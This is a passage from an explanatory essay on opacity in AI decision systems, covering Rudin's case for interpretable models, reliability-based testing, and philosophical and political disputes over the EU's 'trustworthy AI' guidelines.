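Trade secrets are harder, because the company that sold the model wants to protect it from competitors. The agency may never have seen the model's inner workings, and so cannot disclose them. The OECD commentary resolves the conflict largely in the company's favour. It says transparency does not in general extend to source code or proprietary data sets, which may be legally protected and are often too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. The complexity argument is sound for the claimant, who would gain nothing from millions of numerical settings, but much weaker for an auditor with the skill to use them. NIST asks organisations to consider the need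 to safeguard proprietary information. The EU group takes a middle position. It says systems that affect fundamental rights should be open to independent audit, which does not require a company to make its intellectual property openly available. UNESCO's text is again the most demanding, since it accepts that serious threats to human rights may require companies to share code or data.

Gaming means changing one's behaviour to get a better result from a system without changing what the system is supposed to measure. If an agency announced that it flags claims that share a bank account, organised fraudsters would open more accounts. The main texts have no separate rule for this and cover it, if at all, under security. The American order of 2020 addresses it more directly by limiting what federal agencies disclose to protect sensitive law enforcement information.

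The strength of the gaming objection depends on which factors the model uses. An agency can safely publish that it checks declared income against tax records, since the only reliable way for a claimant to pass that check is to declare her income. Publishing that claims filed at night score higher is riskier, because anyone can file in the morning. But an honest claimant would most want to know about factors like the time of filing, which have no bearing on whether she is entitled to the money. Opaque models pick up many such incidental patterns. The agency therefore has the strongest case for keeping secret the factors that most need to be questioned.

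In most of these texts, the organisation that holds the information also judges whether privacy, commercial secrecy or the risk of people gaming the system justifies withholding it. The EU group asks decision-makers to explain such trade-offs, document them and take responsibility for them. Independent audits avoid much of the conflict, because an auditor can examine the factors without revealing them to competitors or fraudsters. The claimant would still not learn why she scored 87, and she would need some reason to trust the auditor's finding that she was scored fairly.

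## Replacing opaque models or relying on testing

The benefits agency in the example could not explain why its model gave a woman's claim a score of 87. It could replace the neural network with a model that its staff can follow from start to finish, or keep the network and test how often its scores are right. Researchers have defended both options, and they disagree about how much accuracy an organisation loses by choosing a readable model and whether good test results can justify a decision that may make someone lose her home.

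### Three sources of opacity

The right remedy depends on why the system is opaque. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons. An organisation may keep the workings secret, to protect a product from competitors or to stop people from gaming it. It may publish everything, but readers may lack the skill to understand code. Or the model's scale and form may make it impossible for anyone to follow, as with the agency's neural network. Burrell used modest examples, a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits.

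Notice, organisational disclosure and documentation that an auditor can see all reduce secrecy. They require only a willing organisation or a law that compels it. A claimant who cannot read code needs an explanation in ordinary language or an expert who can examine the system for her.

None of this overcomes the third kind of opacity. The philosopher Vaassen (2022) points out in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that even the best-trained people may fail to grasp a learned model in full detail. An auditor who had complete documentation and every numerical setting of the agency's network still could not say why the claim scored 87. To explain the calculation itself, the agency needs either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation, which comes from a separate method and may be wrong.

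The distinction matters for COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from its documentation that people could read the formula if the company published it. Publication would therefore make COMPAS transparent, but it would do almost nothing to help people understand the agency's neural network.

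### The case for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants organisations to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, such as those on parole, diagnosis and credit, when an interpretable model performs as well. By 2018 she had worked on many such applications and had not found one that needed a black box. The 2019 paper *The Secrets of Machine Learning* argues that the field developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a few errors do little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one error could be too many.

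She first argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with interpretable columns such as age, income or number of arrests. On such data, she argues, simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones once analysts have prepared the data properly. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by using the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. Interpretability can therefore raise accuracy by helping people see what has gone wrong.

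Rudin drew another example from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on credit, and then explain it. One team, whose work Rudin co-authored, instead submitted an interpretable model, which predicted as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models to exist. A finite set of data usually allows many different models that predict almost equally well. She calls these models a "Rashomon set", after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to understand. An analyst therefore has reason to look for a simple model, but no guarantee of finding one for a particular set of data.

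If an equally accurate interpretable model exists, a black box is worth using only if it has some other advantage, and Rudin mostly finds disadvantages. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced the whole calculation could replace the model. It is also hard to combine a black box's output with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS scores do not reflect how serious the current offence is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Some may not know to do this, and those who do cannot tell how much to adjust the score.

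Long questionnaires add data-entry errors. COMPAS draws on more than 130 items of information. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of items, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. With exactly 130 items and independent errors, the figure is about 73%. Two people with identical histories could then receive different scores because of a typing error.

She attributes the popularity of black boxes partly to money. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, but it would struggle to charge for a rule that anyone can apply by hand. Interpretable models also take more expertise and harder computation to build, and many organisations have nobody trained to build them.

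### A three-rule list and a points score

Rudin's best-known comparison sets COMPAS against a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in any of these cases:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

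The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar accuracy and similar rates of false positives and false negatives. A defendant can check the list in seconds and can object to it, for instance because it treats young men differently from young women.

The comparison is limited evidence about machine learning because, as Rudin says, experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys rather than with a standard learning algorithm. The result suggests that courts were paying for a secret formula without getting better predictions, but it does not show that three rules can match the best model a computer could learn from the same records. Rudin bases that claim on other research, which found interpretable and standard learning methods about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending.

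A points score works a little differently. Another algorithm, RiskSLIM, produced one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. Three of its five items are these:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The other two items also concern prior arrests and can add a point each. The total corresponds to a risk:

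| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages follow the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), where e is about 2.72, so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.72. Suppose a man leaves prison at 22 with three prior arrests, and neither of the other items applies. He scores 2, which gives a risk of 73.1%. A man of 45 with the same record scores 0, which gives a risk of 26.9%. If two of the younger man's arrests belong to someone else with the same name, his correct score is 1, and he can show on paper that the mistake raised his estimated risk from 50.0% to 73.1%.

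The algorithm has to balance accuracy against length. For rule lists, Rudin writes the quantity to minimise as follows:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. RiskSLIM solves a similar problem, using a measure of error suited to probabilities and assigning whole-number points between −10 and 10.

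Anyone who reads the score can also see its limits. The score predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A black box trained on the same records has the same limit, but people are more likely to notice it when they can read the points table.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

In medicine, the standard example of what a readable model can reveal comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia. About one in ten patients died, and the researchers wanted to predict who was at high risk so that hospitals could admit those patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate of the several methods they compared, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Transparent ML* that the team decided the networks were not safe to use on patients. The team instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight.

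Another method in the comparison had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, and this rule worried them. The pattern was real. Doctors considered asthma patients with pneumonia to be in great danger, so they treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. This care reduced deaths, as did the patients' tendency to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had kept those patients alive.

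The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check. Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) tried to combine accuracy with readability with generalised additive models. Such a model has a separate curve for each input, showing for example how risk changes with age, and adds up the values from the curves. Some versions also include a few pairs of inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a points score is a very simple model of this kind.

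Besides asthma, the additive model treated a history of chest pain or heart disease as a sign of lower risk, apparently for similar reasons. The rules from the 1990s mentioned neither condition, and the researchers realised that the problem was wider only when they saw the new model, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the work. They could then correct the model by editing the curves.

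Ordinary testing would not have caught any of this. Developers usually test a model on records they set aside before training. Those records came from patients who had received the same care as the patients in the training data, so relying on the asthma pattern would have improved a model's score. But the readable rules had also missed the patterns involving chest pain and heart disease for some twenty years. A readable model helps only if it contains the pattern and someone with medical knowledge looks at it.

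### Whether the accuracy gap persists

Older comparisons gave Rudin considerable support. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The difference could still matter to an agency that decides a million claims a year. Caruana and colleagues also acknowledged that the simplest readable methods, such as logistic regression and single decision trees, were often significantly less accurate.

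Black-box models have since improved. The strongest methods for making predictions from tables are now tabular foundation models, large neural networks that developers train in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A user gives the network some rows with known outcomes from a new table, and it predicts the outcomes of other rows without further training.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard for such comparisons. They examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that a method should beat its rival about ten times out of eleven. An untuned random forest, a common black-box method, has a fixed rating of 1,000.

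*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings of 99 methods in a report dated 31 October 2026. The table below also includes a measure of how large the differences are. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this measure as the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error is |
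|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model, black box | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost | Hundreds of small decision trees, black box | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model, readable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, untuned | Many decision trees, black box | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model | Fixed weights, readable | 988 | 33.8% |

The explainable boosting machine, a descendant of the additive models used for pneumonia, comes close to XGBoost. The difference in their ratings implies that it should win on more than a third of datasets. It is well ahead of the untuned random forest. A good readable model therefore still does respectably against the black boxes Rudin had in mind in 2018. But the explainable boosting machine should lose to Kumo-Tabular about 98 times in 100, and the gap in errors is large enough to matter in practice. Its rating also slightly overstates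 how well a readable model performs, because this entry combines several versions of the model, which makes it harder to read. A single tuned version scored 1,220.

Rudin's claim, however, concerns a whole process in which people study a readable model and improve the data. The leaderboard does not quite test this, because Erickson and colleagues compared methods on the data as they found them, without letting analysts construct better inputs. They said that such work could change the ranking. It might close the gap, but better inputs could help the black boxes as well.

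Different methods can also perform almost equally well on a particular task. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. It measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Ten methods scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440, with the explainable boosting machine at 0.8430 and the best foundation model at 0.8440.

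The choice of inputs mattered about ten times as much as the choice of method. Earlier work had included answers about existing heart disease diagnoses and chest scans, which often follow from the condition the models were supposed to detect. When the researchers removed those two inputs, every model's performance fell by about 0.05. The readable model was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took 19 minutes.

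However, the foundation models in this study were from 2025, and they rank only slightly above the explainable boosting machine on the TabArena leaderboard. The near tie therefore does not show how the newest models would have done on the same survey.

Researchers are also improving the performance of readable models. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that outperformed older readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and performed as well as XGBoost or slightly worse. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of a foundation model with a weighted average of known outcomes. A bank could see, for instance, that most of the weight behind a refusal came from ten past borrowers who had defaulted. The modified model reached 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the original. It is still only partly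 readable, because an opaque network determines which past borrowers resemble the applicant.

An organisation also cannot rely on one readable method for every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short equations usually performed best at predicting quantities. The study found no stable ranking for sorting cases into two groups, as a loan or parole model does. The methods designed most strongly to keep models short also took much longer to train.

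Interpretable models can therefore no longer be assumed to match the accuracy of black boxes on tabular data, but nor can they be assumed to be always worse. An organisation has to compare the two on its own task. Rudin proposed two rules that would require this. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule suits the current evidence better, because others could see how much accuracy the black box adds in each case and judge whether it is worth the opacity.

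### The case for relying on tests

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew on the history of medicine to argue against demanding explanations from medical AI. Vaassen summarises his point as being that common treatments often work in ways that neither doctors nor researchers fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They can justify both drugs by their effects on patients. In London's view, if medicine accepts a drug on the strength of good trials, it should be able to accept an accurate model on similar grounds.

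Knowing a mechanism can even mislead people. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably believing that these heartbeats were killing them. Doctors learned that two of the drugs increased deaths only when a large trial tested them in 1989.

The comparison with drugs supports less than it might seem to, because drugs have to pass randomised trials, in which researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others and compare the outcomes. Many predictive models have been tested only on old records. The pneumonia network did very well on that kind of test. London's argument supports a hospital's use of an opaque model that has improved patients' outcomes in a trial, but gives much less support for using one that has only been accurate on old records.

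Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the view a more general basis. They apply a theory called computational reliabilism, which says that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. People can judge reliability without following the calculation. They can consider whether developers have checked the software and compared its results with known cases, whether the results hold up when conditions vary, whether the method has a record of success, and whether experts in the field judge it sound.

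A radiologist who uses an opaque model to look for tumours could then have good reason to believe its result without knowing how the model reached it, but that alone would not give her good reason to operate. Durán and Jongsma say that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for deciding what to do, and they expect doctors to deliberate about the result. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, emphasise this difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. A patient may reasonably refuse an operation that a reliable model's result supports, because she values a few good months more than a small chance of several years.

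In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque AI often apply a double standard. Nobody understands in detail how a judge's brain decides on a sentence, and committees can be just as opaque. Yet people accept short explanations of human decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, for example that a job candidate's references were unconvincing. On this view, people should not require a more detailed explanation of a machine's decision than of a judge's. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they made a choice, which strengthens the argument because the reasons a judge gives may not be the ones that moved him.

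The parallel is imperfect. Many philosophers doubt that current AI systems have beliefs and aims, as Vaassen notes, so it is unclear what the equivalent short account would be. A judge can also answer a follow-up question or be persuaded on appeal by a fact he overlooked. And a single model may score every claimant in a country, so that one hidden fault affects all of them, while individual judges have different faults. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2021 that a double standard would be justified. Zerilli and colleagues still have a point against comparing an opaque model with an ideal human decision-maker, because an agency that drops its model will go back to caseworkers, whose error rates it may never have measured.

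### What tests and readable models each miss

A test shows how a system performs under test conditions. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images. The word identified the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs, so the network could fail in a hospital with different equipment. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's secret model. The model rated the air as good while other sources reported dangerous pollution and residents found ash on their cars.

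Supporters of testing can reply that these systems needed better tests. Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran such a test. They trained models on the 2022 survey and applied them, unchanged, to 430,755 people who answered in 2023. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.002, for the opaque models as well as the readable one. This is good reason to rely on the models from one year to the next.

The pneumonia case is harder for advocates of testing to answer. Testing the model on more old records would only have confirmed the asthma pattern. To expose the error by testing, a hospital would have had to let the model decide who went home, and some asthma patients might have died before the results came in. Reading the model was faster and put nobody at risk.

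Reading a model does not reveal everything either, as the heart study also shows. The researchers set the explainable boosting machine, the readable model, to catch about 85% of all past heart attacks. It caught 89.0% of men's but only 75.4% of women's. XGBoost, the opaque model, had an almost identical gap. The researchers measured this unfairness by comparing results for men and women, which anyone can also do with a black box.

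Being able to read the model helped the researchers see where the gap came from. Sex affected the score partly in combination with age, general health and smoking, and deleting the terms that involved sex still left a gap of about four percentage points. The researchers reduced it to one point by also adjusting the baseline for each group. But they achieved much the same by setting separate thresholds for men and women, which worked equally well for XGBoost. Every repair made a positive result a less reliable sign of a past heart attack in one group relative to the other, so someone had to decide which kind of equality mattered more.

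### Reasons owed to the person affected

Vaassen argues that an opaque system can be objectionable even if it is accurate and fair and has been tested in every condition it will meet. People plan their lives around important decisions. They study for a qualification or pay off a debt because they expect it to count. A person who cannot find out what counts towards a job, a university place or an insurance premium loses some of her ability to shape her own life.

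The argument applies to human decisions too, so it avoids the double standard. It also doesn't require a full account of the machine. Vaassen considers a system transparent to someone to the extent that she can grasp what caused its outcomes, which means knowing how the outcomes would change if the causes changed. A person can understand that turning a dial makes a radio louder without knowing anything about the circuits. Similarly, a rejected applicant needs to know that better references would have got her the job, and ideally she would have known this before she applied.

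Tests of overall accuracy show how often a system is right, but not what would change its answer in one case. Rerunning an opaque model with altered inputs can reveal some of the changes that would. A bank might then tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and more savings. Rudin objects that another change, such as a better-paid job, might also have been enough, and that the bank does not know which would be easier for her. If the bank used a points score instead, the applicant could work out every option herself.

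Tested reliability is a better argument for using an opaque model in diagnosis than in decisions that reward or penalise what people do. A patient whose scan shows a tumour mostly wants the model to be right, and can rarely do anything to change what it detects. Someone refused a loan or parole may have years to act on the reasons for the refusal.

### Why language models have no readable replacement

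Rudin's argument depends on data in tables with meaningful columns. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for raw data such as images and sound, where individual values, such as pixels, mean nothing on their own. Even for images, she describes networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of earlier pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, but they choose from a fixed list of species.

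A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes its answer in small fragments of text, choosing each from tens of thousands of candidates or more. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that interpretability is a challenge even for relatively simple models when they have more than two possible answers. A language model also bases each choice on all the text before it, using billions of numerical settings. Nobody has built a model that people can follow and that converses, translates contracts or writes working programs at a comparable level, so a rule requiring organisations to use an equally good interpretable model would not help here.

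This does not justify every use of a language model. A bank that uses one to approve or refuse loans has chosen an opaque method for a task that already has good readable ones. It could instead use the language model to extract facts from letters and payslips into a table, then make the decision with a points score. The extraction would remain opaque, but staff could check each fact against the document it came from.

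For tasks that need a language model, organisations can only rely on testing and the other safeguards that the EU guidelines allow for black boxes. Testing is also harder for language models, because reliability depends on the task, and people use the same model to draft letters, fix software and ask about chest pain. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise discharge notes can check a sample of the summaries against the notes, but the developer of a general chatbot cannot do the same for everything the public might ask it.

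## The objection that only people and institutions can be trustworthy

Many philosophers deny that an AI system can earn trust, although people who favour readable models and people who rely on testing both assume it can and disagree about how. In these philosophers' view, the woman whose housing payments stopped can trust or distrust the caseworker, the benefits agency or the company that built the fraud model, but it makes no sense for her to trust the model. Some critics also object to how the phrase "trustworthy AI" entered policy, and suspect that companies used it to delay regulation.

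### Trust, betrayal and goodwill

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines, criticised them in a newspaper article within a day of their publication in April 2019. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted the article as *Expert commentary*. Metzinger considered the guidelines the best text in the world on the subject, but also a compromise he was not proud of. He wrote that their guiding idea of trustworthy AI was "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also worried that good, robust AI would make an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically.

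Metzinger did not argue for the conceptual claim at length. The argument comes from older philosophical work, which *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* (Freiman, 2022) traces to the 1980s. In 1986 Annette Baier observed that people can feel betrayed by someone they trusted, but only disappointed by something they merely relied on. A driver whose car breaks down may be furious, but the car has not betrayed her. Some philosophers explain the difference by saying that trust assumes goodwill in the other party, and others by saying it assumes that the other party has made a commitment and will respond to being counted on. A fraud model meets neither condition, because it has no goodwill and has made no commitments.

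Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used this work to criticize the EU guidelines. He also considered a third account, on which trusting someone just means calculating that they will probably do what one expects. AI can meet that condition, but Ryan thinks this is reliance rather than trust. He wants policymakers to say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

Ryan may be right about what trust is, but replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would leave out much of what the guidelines ask for. A fraud model could rank claims reliably and still leak claimants' data or flag single mothers twice as often as others. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that reliability is only one part of trustworthiness in European policy.

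### Bryson's case for accountability

Five weeks before the expert group published its draft, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argued in *AI & Global Governance* that no one can trust AI and that no one should need to.

Bryson first argues that trust holds only between peers. AI, in her argument, is a set of techniques for developing software, and people are not the peers of software. The premise that trust requires peers is doubtful, since children trust their parents and patients trust surgeons without being their equals. If "peer" means another person, the premise assumes what she wants to prove.

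Bryson's second argument, which is better and does not depend on the first, is that engineers can build AI so that others can hold its makers to account, and then nobody has to take the system on trust. Developers can measure how likely a system is to perform its task. They can log who wrote the code, when and why, which data they used and how they tested the result. Bryson rejects the criticism that AI is too complex for this. She argues that societies have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are far harder to inspect than any software. She also writes that after every fatal crash of a driverless car, the world learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did.

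Such logs can show who is responsible even when nobody can explain the output. A court would not need to understand the network to hold the benefits agency liable for an unlawful suspension.

Bryson mainly fears that organisations will blame the machine. She warns that an AI system with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company", because its owners could shift their obligations onto it. Her objection to trusting AI is therefore an argument for regulating the people who make and use it. In *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), Bryson called the EU's AI Act a "rock-solid piece of legislation", even though it refers to "trustworthy" AI.

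### Relying without checking

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, and a group of Swiss researchers jointly answered the consultation on the 2018 draft. In their response, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, the main author, Michele Loi, asked what "trustworthy" adds to "ethical" or "reliable", and who is supposed to trust whom.

Loi's most original point is that a framework built on records, audits and explanations may offer people a substitute for trust. Trusting someone means being willing to rely on them without being able to check what they do, or even needing to, whereas transparency lets people check. Loi still considers transparency useful, but thinks it plays only a complementary role, since people who trust a system will rarely ask to see its records.

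Checking and trusting conflict less when different people do them. An auditor examines the agency's records so that thousands of claimants do not have to. One person can also do both at different times. Suppose a caseworker compares 500 flagged claims with the results of the investigations, finds the scores reliable, and stops double-checking each score. Transparency gives people grounds for checking less in this way. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (October 2026) describes an account by Ferrario and colleagues that fits the caseworker's case. On their view, to trust a medical algorithm is to rely on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable.

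Relaxing checks on a system is risky if the system changes. Loi asked whether a model is still the same system after its developers retrain it, and whether people should then reconsider their trust. If the company retrains the fraud model on new cases, the caseworker's 500 comparisons are evidence about a version that no longer exists. She needs to know about the update so that she can check again.

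The word also leaves open what anyone is claiming. Someone who calls the fraud model trustworthy could mean at least five things:

- They trust it to work properly and safely.
- It deserves the trust of the people who use or encounter it.
- Those people judge it to be trustworthy.
- Those people experience it as trustworthy.
- It deserves everybody's trust.

A survey could show whether people consider the model trustworthy, but finding out whether they are right would require examining the model and how it is used. The model could also deserve the agency's trust but not the claimants', for example if it finds most fraud at low cost but often suspends honest people.

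Recent work has not resolved the ambiguity. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed papers from two leading conferences on AI and society and found seven conceptions of trustworthiness. Some researchers base it on transparency and others on demonstrated reliability, even if the system is opaque. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) objects that the AI Act contains no analysis of what trusting an AI system means. Philosophers often treat trust as a relation with three parts: the person who trusts, who or what they trust, and what they expect the trusted party to do. "Trustworthy AI" names only what is trusted. Adding the other two parts makes the claim testable, as in "caseworkers can trust this model to rank housing claims by risk of error".

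### Trusting the people behind the system

The most common reply to Metzinger is that "trusting a machine" is shorthand for trusting the people behind it. The expert group adopted a version of this reply before Metzinger's article appeared. According to Smuha, critics of the draft had objected that trust belongs to relationships between people. The group then added a paragraph saying that trustworthiness concerns both the system and all the people and processes around it. Metzinger's charge therefore fits the draft better than the final text, though the final text still says that an AI system can be trustworthy.

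Freiman describes a more demanding version by the philosophers Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong. They think people can sensibly trust an AI system only if "system" includes the humans who run it. That larger system must be reliable, monitor its own limits, consider the interests of its most vulnerable users, and disclose its workings and goals, including who profits. They doubt that anyone can sell trustworthiness as a ready-made label. If two benefits agencies bought the same fraud model but only one answered appeals within a week, claimants would have better reason to trust that agency, and testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

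Freiman explains the phrase more than he defends it. He shares the worry that people who call machines trustworthy will hold the wrong party responsible. But he expects the term to stay because too many policymakers, engineers and investors already use it, and he thinks philosophers would waste their effort correcting them. He would rather philosophers studied who has power over AI and why some communities distrust it. Distrust can be useful because proper oversight can turn it into vigilance that keeps institutions in check, as *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) also argues.

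### Whether a tool can have obligations

Other philosophers defend the phrase more directly by denying that trustworthiness requires goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* (March 2026) discusses the best developed account, by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that an artefact gets obligations from its functions. Some functions come from its designers' intentions, and others from a history of performing successfully. An AI system with strong dispositions to fulfil both kinds of obligation is as trustworthy as it can be. Goodwill would add to its trustworthiness but isn't required.

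This account makes sense of the phrase "trustworthy AI", but it seems to count too many systems as trustworthy. If the company designed the fraud model to cut spending by discouraging claims, a model that frightened off honest claimants would be doing what its designers intended. The account would need a further standard to rule this out, and the lists of requirements in policy documents are one attempt to supply it.

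*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) rejects the theory's starting point because its authors doubt that a tool can have the relevant kind of commitments or obligations. They are more open to the idea for systems that developers do not treat as tools. Some AI researchers want systems that only answer questions and make predictions, while others, including those working on Anthropic's Claude models, treat a system as something that people could appropriately trust. The paper argues that the concept of honesty applies to systems treated this way, and takes no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person. Metzinger's flat statement about machines is therefore more contested for conversational systems than for a model that only produces a score.

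Two other papers suggest that part of the dispute is verbal. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) distinguishes trust between humans from trust between humans and AI. Both involve reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability, but the ethical part differs. Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, sees no need for a second kind of moral trust. She argues that encouraging people to trust something that cannot be morally trustworthy is both wrong and unnecessary, because accurate information about reliability is enough to guide how far they should depend on it. Neither position would change what a hospital should tell its doctors about a diagnostic model's error rates.

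### The expert group's members and the red lines

The political objection concerns who wrote the EU guidelines and what they took out. Industry had about half of the 52 seats in the group that wrote them. AlgorithmWatch counted 24 members from business, 17 academics, five from civil society and six others, such as the EU's agency for fundamental rights. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company employees, or 26 industry members with lobby associations included, and only four experts in ethics.

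According to Metzinger, the group first asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines". Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the same and attributed the removal to the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby association. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

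Anyone can check the membership, which is public, and confirm that the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear in the final guidelines. The claims about who removed them and why rest on the testimony of two members who lost the argument. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on some passages, confirms in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that these passages did not reach the final text. He shares Metzinger's view of industry's role but does not establish who rejected them.

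Smuha, who coordinated the group and so had a stake in its reputation, describes the process differently. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, which meant that no side could impose its views. Every member could file a dissenting opinion, and none did. She writes that opinions on the most controversial points often did not divide by type of stakeholder. Her argument about consensus is limited, because requiring consensus also makes it easier for one side to keep text out.

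The deletion of a section on long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control, supports what she says about the group's divisions. The published draft contained the section, but the final version reduces it to a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, an ethicist and a philosopher, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. AlgorithmWatch, which is not an ally of industry, had also criticised the section for lacking scientific evidence.

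Metzinger's complaint that nothing in the guidelines is non-negotiable is also too strong. The final text says that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may trade them off. It also lists covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as critical concerns. But it does not ban any particular use, and a company can accept that dignity is absolute much more easily than it can accept a ban on its product.

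### Ethics washing and the law that followed

Metzinger calls the broader strategy "ethics washing". In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he accused companies of organising and cultivating ethical debates to hold off real regulation. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he said that companies had openly threatened to leave Europe if it regulated them, but he accepted as good their argument that strict standards could drive research to countries with low standards. Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, replied directly to Smuha and called the guidelines a "procrastination of effective law enforcement".

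Smuha answers that the Commission had asked the group for voluntary guidelines, so critics who wanted binding rules were blaming the wrong people. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had suspended work on new ones. She presents the guidelines as one step in a longer process. In June 2019, less than three months after publishing them, the group told the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

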